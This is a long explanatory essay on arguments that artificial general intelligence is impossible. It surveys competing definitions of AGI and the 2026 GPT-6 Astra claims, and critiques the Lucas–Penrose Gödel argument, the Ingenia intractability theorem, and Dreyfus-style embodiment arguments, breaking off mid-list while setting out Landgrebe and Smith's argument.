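# Claims that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and their effect on the debate about AI risk

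## What people deny when they say AGI is impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. People who study and build AI disagree about whether such a system already exists, is close, or is possible at all. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Five weeks later, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, repeated the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is "mathematically impossible".

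These statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith use "AGI" to mean a machine that could equal or exceed human intelligence, and their argument concerns everything a human mind does. Brockman was presenting a product, GPT-6 Astra, which fills in forms, edits spreadsheets and helps with research mathematics. A reader could accept both that Astra outdoes people at a great deal of work and that no machine will ever reproduce everything a human mind does.

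Astra grew out of the large language model (LLM), a neural network that engineers train to predict text. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers predicting the next word a special skill. In his view, doing it well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so the network learns to do things nobody directly trained it to do. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for finishing longer and longer tasks, and connect it to other software.

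Narrow AI does one kind of thing. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person and does nothing else. At the other extreme, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The paper sets a much lower bar for AGI, roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Its reasoning is that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models are.

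A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a model in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the model must work out the goal and a plan. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard set-up and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so even a simple score depends on what the evaluator counts as part of "the system".

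### Three definitions and one system

Three definitions of AGI come up again and again, and they measure different things.

- The Charter of OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks.
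- Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, describes the older research meaning: AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond".

By Goertzel's account, a Maryland researcher named Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. They thought "Real AI" too controversial and settled on a suggestion from Shane Legg, who some twenty years later co-wrote the DeepMind levels. Goertzel never expected complete generality, and concedes that every real intelligence will be better at some problems than at others. According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel means a machine that can make inferences well beyond its training data, whether or not it matches an adult human.

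The meaning of "AGI" has since changed. Musser wrote in September 2026 that business leaders took over the term from a small group of unfashionable researchers, and that people then began to conflate generality with superhuman ability. A system can have either without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first LLMs were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. A sceptic who denies that AGI is possible in the newer sense may therefore not object to the older one.

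The DeepMind scheme rates performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists its performance thresholds. An "Emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso system, while chatbots of around 2024 counted as Emerging AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scheme classes systems as either narrow or general, when breadth surely comes in degrees too.

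Astra has not been shown to meet the Charter's definition, which requires a model, working largely alone, to beat people at most of the work that anyone pays for. Benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of this, and Astra's results are uneven. The AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (which tests the use of ordinary computer programs) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A great deal of valuable work is also physical.

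Astra has probably risen above the lowest of the DeepMind levels. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's game levels. But a "Competent" rating requires a comparison with skilled adults across most tasks, and one benchmark is far too narrow for that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer framework that builds on the levels, argues that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Even the lowest DeepMind level has "AGI" in its name, so someone could have cited the levels to announce AGI in 2023.

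Goertzel has been using Astra, and told Musser that it lacks a creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. He therefore doesn't consider it AGI. Agüera y Arcas has held since a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI already exists: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Both men put generality first, but they define it differently. Agüera y Arcas means the open-ended range of things one can ask a model to do, whereas Goertzel means how far the model can go beyond what it has already seen.

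*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six families of definition. The claim passed under definitions that look only at task performance. It failed under graded schemes like DeepMind's, under definitions modelled on psychological testing, and under those that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and the sixth family consists of people who refuse the question. One author chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution. They also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on the ARC-AGI tests of new-skill learning scored 24% on the private problems. Astra's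 scores on a later version are reason to at least re-examine the skill-learning verdict, although ARC Prize itself warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

### Five claims

"AGI is impossible", "AGI is hype" and "that isn't AGI" sound like versions of one opinion. They are not, and it helps to give the different positions names:

1. The impossibility claim: no machine, or no computer, could ever be an AGI.
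2. The meaninglessness claim: "general intelligence" picks out nothing definite, so nothing could count as AGI.
3. The wrong-method claim: AGI is possible, but present methods, chiefly LLMs, will not reach it.
4. The not-yet claim: a particular existing system does not count as AGI.
5. The arrival claim: some existing system is already AGI.

One working AGI would refute the impossibility claim if both sides had agreed beforehand on what the machine must do, but they seldom have. Landgrebe and Smith do name capacities that they think no program can reproduce, including dialogue and spontaneous adaptation to novel situations, and these could be tested. But they distrust benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data, so the test would have to be one they accept. Critics can also challenge the proof itself. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply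 to the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, argues that they show only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and that a machine may not need a perfect model of human thought anyway.

Building a working machine would not refute the claim that AGI is a meaningless term, because critics would ask what the machine was an example of. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, puts the claim bluntly in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Refuting her would require either a definition that rival camps accept and that gives the same answer whoever applies it, or evidence that the abilities in question tend to occur together. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a milder claim, that the term has a meaning only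 relative to a stated spread of tasks, a way of scoring them and a limit on resources. Anyone can accept this and still call a system AGI, as long as they say for which tasks.

An LLM that became an AGI would refute the wrong-method claim. Brockman considers the matter settled, and said of text models in April 2026 that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), but his forecast does not refute the claim. A harder problem is deciding what counts as the same method. Today's models use other programs to make up for their weaknesses and write notes to themselves because they lack a lasting memory. If such a combination became an AGI, a sceptic could credit the additions and keep the claim. Critics who want their claim to be testable should say in advance which additions would amount to a new method. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, comes close to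 this when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

Once the system and the definition of AGI are fixed, evidence against the not-yet claim is evidence for the arrival claim, and vice versa. To settle such disputes, the critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks, and they would count success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. An arrival claim without such a standard is very hard to refute. Even a well-supported not-yet claim covers only the system it names, so someone has to make the case again for each new release.

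Some of these claims are incompatible. People who hold the wrong-method claim believe that AGI is possible, so they disagree with Landgrebe and Smith, although both camps often make the same complaint about hype. Other claims can be held together, as when Landgrebe and Smith think that AGI is impossible and therefore that no existing system qualifies. Someone can even call the term meaningless and add that today's models fall short of it under any definition.

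The people who run AI companies also combine claims, but to suggest that AGI has arrived or is close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested in the same conversation that it is "sort of" here, the Australian magazine Information Age reported. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and then said "we're into the AGI era now", though the threshold might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. Asked at the Astra briefing whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. These statements are consistent if they mean that the word is vague and that, on most people's understanding of it, we are about there. That is a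 much weaker claim than to have built a machine that meets the Charter's definition.

Headlines leave out most of this. In Constantin's headline, Brockman says that AGI has arrived, but in the remarks quoted in the article he leaves readers to decide for themselves. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports him as saying that Astra could eventually be seen as the arrival of AGI, which is a prediction about future opinion. Reporters also used different definitions. Constantin gave OpenAI's as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Franzen (2026), writing the same day in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had once meant a system able to do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as humans. "All" is a far stricter condition than the Charter's "most", and a model could meet the Charter's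 condition while falling far short of the stricter one. The reporters are not wholly to blame, since OpenAI has published both the Charter's wording and, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the looser phrase about being smarter. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the general problem an "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use the same word and assume they mean the same thing.

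### Why the claims matter to the debate about risk

Many warnings about AI start from a machine of very broad ability. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, describes "full" AGI as a system that can perform, on its own, roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or above. It describes superintelligence as, at a minimum, many AGIs more capable than the best human experts, running at 100 times human speed. Someone sure that no such machine can exist has no reason to consider the rest of the argument, such as what goals the machine would have or whether anybody could stop it. Landgrebe and Smith make this connection in the subtitle of their book, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and in their 2026 essay, which offers the impossibility of AGI as the answer to talk of machines that will "switch off" mankind.

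The other forms of denial are less reassuring. The claim that AGI is not possible yet is reassuring only until the next model comes out, and the claim that current methods can't produce it is reassuring only until someone changes the methods. Calling the term "AGI" meaningless is an objection to the wording of the warning, and it leaves open whether the same danger could be described without that term.

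Some safety promises also depend on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No project will ever meet that condition if Landgrebe and Smith are right, and it is already too late to keep the promise if OpenAI has built AGI, as Brockman claims.

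## Arguments from logic and computational complexity

Others had argued before Landgrebe and Smith that mathematics rules out a machine with a human mind. The best-known argument of this kind starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument works, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

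By contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that the mind is a kind of computation. They argue that engineers could never find the right program by training a machine on examples, because the search would take far too long.

### What the mathematician is supposed to see

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which have a fixed list of axioms and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones, so a clerk could check any proof without understanding it. Suppose that a formal system F covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel found a way to write, in the language of F, a statement G about numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G".

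Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is mechanical, and F contains enough arithmetic to express the check, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. Since G is the statement that F does not prove G, G is a true statement in F's own language that F cannot prove.

Lucas applies this to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has finitely many built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. With enough paper, someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, and any run of the machine would correspond to a proof. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system, which has its own G. The machine can't produce G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas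 concludes that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. Adding a random element makes no difference in his view, because the machine may choose at random only between steps that the rules allow.

One response is to add G to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas replies that this makes a different machine, whose formal system has a new G. A rule that adds such axioms forever would not solve the problem, because the rule has a finite description, so the enlarged system still contains a truth it can't prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then points to something it cannot do.

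Alan Turing's related theorem, which is directly about computers, would have been the more natural choice. Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, admitted that Turing's theorem is much easier to prove and applies more obviously to machines. He preferred Gödel's because it gave him "something more", namely truth. His argument needs a person who recognises that G is true, as well as a machine that can't prove it.

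### Turing's answer and the problem of consistency

Turing had already answered what he called the mathematical objection in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that for any given machine there are questions it will get wrong or never answer. But he pointed out that people often get questions wrong too, and that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits. He added that finding a question that one machine can't answer correctly is only a "petty triumph" over that machine, because another machine may well be able to answer it.

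Lucas says this last remark misses the point. He is asking whether any one machine could do everything a mind can do, not whether minds are better than machines. If every machine fails somewhere that the mind succeeds, then no machine is the same as a mind, however trivial the failures are. That seems right, but it assumes that the mind succeeds each time, and Turing had also remarked that nobody had shown this.

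There is good reason to doubt Lucas's argument. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* a formal system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true. Ordinary formal systems of arithmetic can prove this conditional themselves, so here the person has no advantage over the machine. The person adds the belief that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So to outdo a machine that supposedly captures all of his own mathematical thinking, Lucas would have to know that the machine is consistent, which means knowing that his own thinking is consistent.

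Almost all mathematicians believe that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence, G. A machine that works from the standard axioms of set theory can prove that arithmetic is consistent, and can therefore prove G too. So accepting G for a small system doesn't set people apart from machines. The argument needs a person who can judge the consistency of every system, including the one that describes that person.

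Lucas spends several pages on the possibility, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him in conversation, that people are inconsistent machines. He answers that anything can be derived in an inconsistent system, whereas people don't assert just anything. When they notice a contradiction, they take something back. He compares their inconsistencies to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He also thinks a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and can in a sense "decide to be consistent" by resolving to remove any contradiction it finds.

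Resolving to correct the contradictions one finds isn't enough, because others may remain. Lucas himself brings up naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until it turned out to be contradictory. And if an informal hunch about one's own consistency is good enough for a person, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't have the hunch too, since neither Lucas nor the machine would have proved that they were consistent.

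The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that would adopt some unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replies that any such machine follows rules for choosing its axioms, so one can apply Gödel's method to those rules. In his own footnote, however, Lucas requires that a program could list the axioms. A machine that may withdraw an axiom at any time provides no such list of the ones it will keep, because it is never clear which will survive. So Gödel's theorem does not apply, in the simple way Lucas needs, to the axioms the machine finally keeps.

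A year after Lucas's article, C. H. Whiteley replied in the same journal. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) calls the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's best-known example against it is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently say so. Nobody would infer that everyone else has a non-mechanical power of insight that Lucas lacks. Any reasoner, human or machine, is badly placed to assert some truths about itself.

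Penrose argued more cautiously that mathematicians do not discover truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a false result. Even if this is true, they might be following a procedure that is slightly unsound, or one that is sound but too complicated for anybody to check. A brain that evolved to find food and mates could easily work in either way. Penrose thought both possibilities implausible and looked for a physical process in the brain that no computer could imitate. He proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, but few physicists and neuroscientists support the proposal.

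AI systems have solved open problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but this does not refute Lucas. He accepted in 1961 that machines would become far better than people at producing truths of arithmetic. When a proof-checking program accepts an AI's proof, the AI has produced a theorem of a formal system, and Lucas always said machines could produce theorems. To refute him directly, a consistent machine would have to produce its own Gödel sentence as true, and no proof of a famous conjecture does that.

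The proofs do undermine the more popular idea that finding new mathematics takes a kind of insight no computation could supply, an idea that gave Penrose's books much of their appeal. The problems that AI has solved evidently didn't require such insight. As far as anyone knows, the standard axioms of set theory are also strong enough to prove nearly everything that human mathematicians have ever proved. The record of human mathematics therefore gives no sign of a power beyond formal systems, and Lucas and Penrose have to base their case on the Gödel statements alone.

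It is also unclear how to apply Lucas's test to a modern AI model. A language model makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so the statements it would assert are not the theorems of a consistent system, and nothing prevents it from outputting its Gödel sentence, G. A person could not pass the test either, because seeing that G is true requires knowing that the program is consistent, and nobody could certify that for a program with perhaps a trillion parameters.

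Even if Lucas is right, his argument would matter little for AGI in the usual sense. He says that engineers may one day reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that a machine could do much better than people "in nearly all respects". Its one weakness would be a question that Lucas calls niggling, even trivial. A machine that outdid everyone at science, law and engineering but got stuck on one enormous statement about its own program would easily meet OpenAI's definition of AGI.

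Lucas makes an even larger concession at the end of his article. Turing had suggested that a complicated enough machine might start to have ideas of its own, much as a nuclear pile sustains a chain reaction above a critical size. Lucas answers that this may be so, but that such a thing "would cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". In his view, people would have found a new way to create a mind, out of valves and relays. This protects his thesis by definition, but it is little help to anyone who wants to know what companies might build, because their question is not about what counts as a machine. Ordinary digital computers, though, remain Turing machines however large they get. Lucas would therefore have had to say that they can never become minds, and that claim depends on the Gödel argument again.

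### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues named their result after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI with machine learning. They gave her every advantage and asked whether she could succeed in a realistic amount of time.

Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of human behaviour, which they call the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example is a pair, consisting of a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it, *b*. Both are strings of ones and zeros, and *n* is the length of the strings that describe situations. For every situation there is a set $B_s$ of behaviours that people might show, out of a larger set *B* of all possible behaviours. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

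$$p_{\text{program}} \ge p_{\text{guess}} + \epsilon(n).$$

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The first term on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing blindly, which is the size of $B_s$ divided by the size of *B*. The second term, $\epsilon(n)$, is the margin by which the program must beat a blind guess. This margin may be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as $1/n^2$. Suppose *n* is 100 and 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like. Guessing works 1% of the time, so with a margin of $1/n^2$, a program that gave a human-like reply 1.01% of the time would be good enough. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that is not negligible.

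She also has data with no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist. According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is still intractable: given standard assumptions about computation, no method solves it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by reduction, the usual way to show that a problem is hard. They show that a fast solution to their problem would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives a source of examples, each consisting of a string *x* and a label *y* that is either 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things holds. Either some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size does better than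 a coin toss, except by a vanishingly small amount. The task is to decide which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different.

Now suppose that Ingenia did have a fast method. Someone facing Perfect-vs-Chance could use it like this:

1. Treat each string *x* as a "situation" and its label *y* as the "behaviour", and set the size limit *K* equal to *k*.
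2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples and count how often it gets the label right.
4. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If no small program can beat a coin toss, Ingenia's method won't find one, and the answer to Perfect-vs-Chance is correct. If a perfect predictor exists, her method must soon find a program noticeably better than chance, and the answer is correct with high probability. Every step is fast, so Perfect-vs-Chance would have a fast solution. Hirahara showed that it has none, so Ingenia has no such method.

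To see why the task might be hopeless, suppose there are only ten sensible things to say at each turn of a conversation.

| Turns | Possible conversations | Time to go through them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | about 3,200 years |
| 30 | 10<sup>30</sup> | about 32 trillion years |

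The number of possible conversations doesn't prove that learning is impossible, although a machine that had to learn separately how to continue each one would never have enough examples. There are about 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and children learn to add any of them from a few dozen exercises, because one rule covers every pair. How hard something is to learn depends on whether there are rules to find and whether the learner is likely to find them.

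Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make all the pieces and put them together would be a fast solution to the whole problem.

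### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, soon pointed out that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning between the informal argument and the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, $\mathcal{D}$ is a source of human behaviour. In the reduction, it is any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. The reduction depends on this broader meaning because it feeds Ingenia's method the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as a somewhat unnatural problem with "no special connection to human cognition".

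So a learning method could, without contradiction, work well on human behaviour and be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* efficiently generated pattern. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. Cryptography depends on it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input with a short, simple program, but nobody expects to work out the program from the scrambled results.

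Most human behaviour has structure, unlike the output of a hash function. People speak in sentences, mostly answer the questions they are asked, and make legal moves when they play chess. Photographs have structure too, since neighbouring points tend to have similar colours and an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Learning systems use such regularities through inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some kinds of pattern before others. A convolutional neural network, for instance, searches every part of an image for the same small patterns, which makes it good at photographs but would not help with random data.

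According to Guerzhoy, the argument mistakenly treats a worst-case result as though it were about one particular problem. He draws a comparison with satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can be set so that they meet a given list of conditions. SAT as a whole is a standard example of an intractable problem, but if every condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve it quickly even when the list is very long. The intractability of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular list is hard, and one has to look at that list to find out.

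A result in *The Relativity of AGI* shows how severe a worst-case standard is, although it concerns how to score a system, not how to train one. If a critic can choose how much weight each task in a finite set gets, the lowest average score the critic can give a system is its score on its worst task, because the critic can put all the weight there. A system that scores 99% on ninety-nine tasks and zero on the hundredth would get zero. Any human would also get zero if the hundredth task were one they couldn't do at all, so nobody would count as generally intelligent under a standard that requires success under every possible weighting.

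Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour really is close to arbitrary, and some of what they write supports this. They describe human intelligence as able to take in arbitrary beliefs and solve arbitrary new problems, and they note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour should include examples as hard as any that a computer can generate.

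Guerzhoy finds this repair harder than it looks. People have little working memory, so they carry out long computations on paper. If the data include the paper, learning may become much easier, since every intermediate step is visible. If the data leave the paper out, the problem may become unnaturally hard. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this has no bearing on whether a machine could learn to hold a conversation. People may also only ever carry out algorithms that are already known, or nearly so, and a machine could then learn those from published code. To repair the theorem, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both provably unlearnable and interesting in its own right.

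*Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by van Rooij and Guest, repeats the theorem as an established result and does not address the objection about arbitrary data. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". The preprint adds that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition in any reliable way. The journal version says more cautiously that such systems cannot *realistically* do so in a reliable, domain-general way. That claim is easier to defend, but the theorem as it stands doesn't support it either.

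Another problem with the remark about the sun is that a result about growth rates doesn't give a number of years. A method that took 1.01<sup>*n*</sup> steps would count as intractable because its running time grows exponentially, but at *n* = 1,000 it would need only about 21,000 steps. A method that took *n*<sup>10</sup> steps would count as tractable but would need 10<sup>30</sup> steps at the same size. A forecast based on intractability requires knowing how fast the difficulty grows and how large *n* is for the situations people face, and the proof doesn't provide either.

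### Would the theorem forbid learning that already works?

Guerzhoy's most effective argument replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. Every step works just as it did before, so the proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same substitution works with a trivial task, such as telling dark images from bright ones. Machines can learn both tasks, so a proof that would rule them out must be missing something, and this one includes no facts about the particular data.

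People who defend the theorem could say that photographs are a narrow domain, whereas the theorem is about general intelligence, but nothing in the reduction uses generality. Children also learn to behave like human beings from a limited number of examples, which they couldn't do if no learner could. The natural answer is that children don't start from nothing, because evolution has given them a brain suited to the task. That is surely true, but it means that the right inductive bias makes the problem manageable. Whether engineers can find such a bias without the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had is then a question about engineering.

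Present-day language models are a more direct test. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI fails to meet even the very low standard they set. This is hard to believe. Almost every random string of letters is a hopeless reply to a question, so a program that replied sensibly even one time in a hundred would beat chance by an enormous margin, and current models do far better than that. The theorem concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no such observation could contradict it, but it also can't show that any particular system fails.

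They also warn that AI will be wrong "in exponentially many situations", however much it improves. That may be true and still not matter much. A machine that went wrong in one in a million of the 100 billion billion twenty-turn conversations in the table would go wrong in 100 trillion of them, but it would be right 99.9999% of the time if all the conversations were equally likely. The standard in the theorem is an average, weighted by how often each situation comes up, so a system could fail in a vast number of situations and still pass comfortably. Rare failures can be serious, and a system that handles common situations well may do badly in strange ones, but one finds that out by testing the system.

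Even a repaired proof would not show that AGI is impossible, because the theorem is about imitating people. A program meets its standard only by doing something that a person might have done in the same situation. A chess program that finds a winning move no person would consider fails, and so does a program that proves a mathematical result in a way no mathematician would. Most definitions of AGI are based on how well a system performs, not on whether it performs like a person. The rewards that developers use in later training also give a model a target other than human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, but the goal they set for her is not the one that most AI companies are pursuing.

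Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable. Perhaps nobody will ever find the inductive biases it would require. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and their complaint about companies that talk as if there were one is fair. To prove that training can't produce AGI, however, someone would first have to define "human-like" precisely, and then show that the data people actually generate are too hard to learn from.

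## Arguments from the body, context and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that computers would have trouble with ordinary skills, an objection that does not depend on Gödel's theorems. He began criticising AI research in the early 1960s, while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked symbolic AI, the leading approach of the time, in which researchers represented facts as symbols and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them.

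In Dreyfus's view, rules cover only a small part of what people do. Someone with an unfamiliar problem may work through it step by step, but people don't recognise a face, drive to work or find the right thing to say that way. They size up the situation and respond. Their bodies, purposes and culture give them a sense of what matters, and most of what they could pay attention to never occurs to them. A programmer who tried to write down this sense of relevance would need a rule for when each rule applies, then more rules for applying those, and so on.

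Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. In 1957 Herbert A. Simon, a pioneer of the approach, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus correctly said this wouldn't happen. By the early 1990s most AI researchers had also given up the idea that human thought consists mainly of manipulating symbols. The systems that eventually got good at recognising faces and speech were neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Dreyfus agreed in 1992 that such networks can capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise.

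His more specific doubts have held up less well. In the mid-1960s he remarked that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and soon afterwards a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested, fairly, that he had never said computers would never play chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, he could still say that chess is isolated from the rest of human life, but the same isn't true of conversation. As late as 2007 he thought a program would need a model of human needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving before it could tell what is significant to people. Nobody built such a model into LLMs, yet they can usually work out what a vague request means. Much of the background that Dreyfus thought people could get only by living a human life can be recovered from what people have written.

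The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived this kind of argument. *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (Sandle, 2026) describes him as asking which parts of human intelligence "should not be mistaken for computation". A Chinese news item, *82岁美国计算机科学家彼得·J·丹宁称真正人类级AI不可实现，为何颠覆AI界百年共识？* (Sina, 2026), reports his view that human-level AI is unattainable because nobody can encode five kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. He is probably right if "encode" means that a programmer writes the knowledge down, but no programmer writes down what a neural network learns. His argument therefore works only if tacit knowledge also leaves no trace in anything a machine could learn from.

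People often mention John Searle's Chinese room alongside Dreyfus, but Searle's argument is about whether machines understand, not how capable they can be. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. The answers are so good that there seems to be a native speaker inside, but the person still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He may be right, but he assumes from the start that the answers are excellent and sets no limit on what a machine could do, so his argument bears little on risk. For example, a weapon designed by a machine would work just as well if the machine didn't understand what it was doing.

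### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny the capable behaviour too. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, say that they go "one step further" than Searle, because they reject the very idea that a computer could reproduce human conversation. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) extends the claim to human intelligence as a whole. Put together with their paper of October 2026, the argument runs roughly as follows:

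1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Intelligent human behaviour comes from a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social environment.
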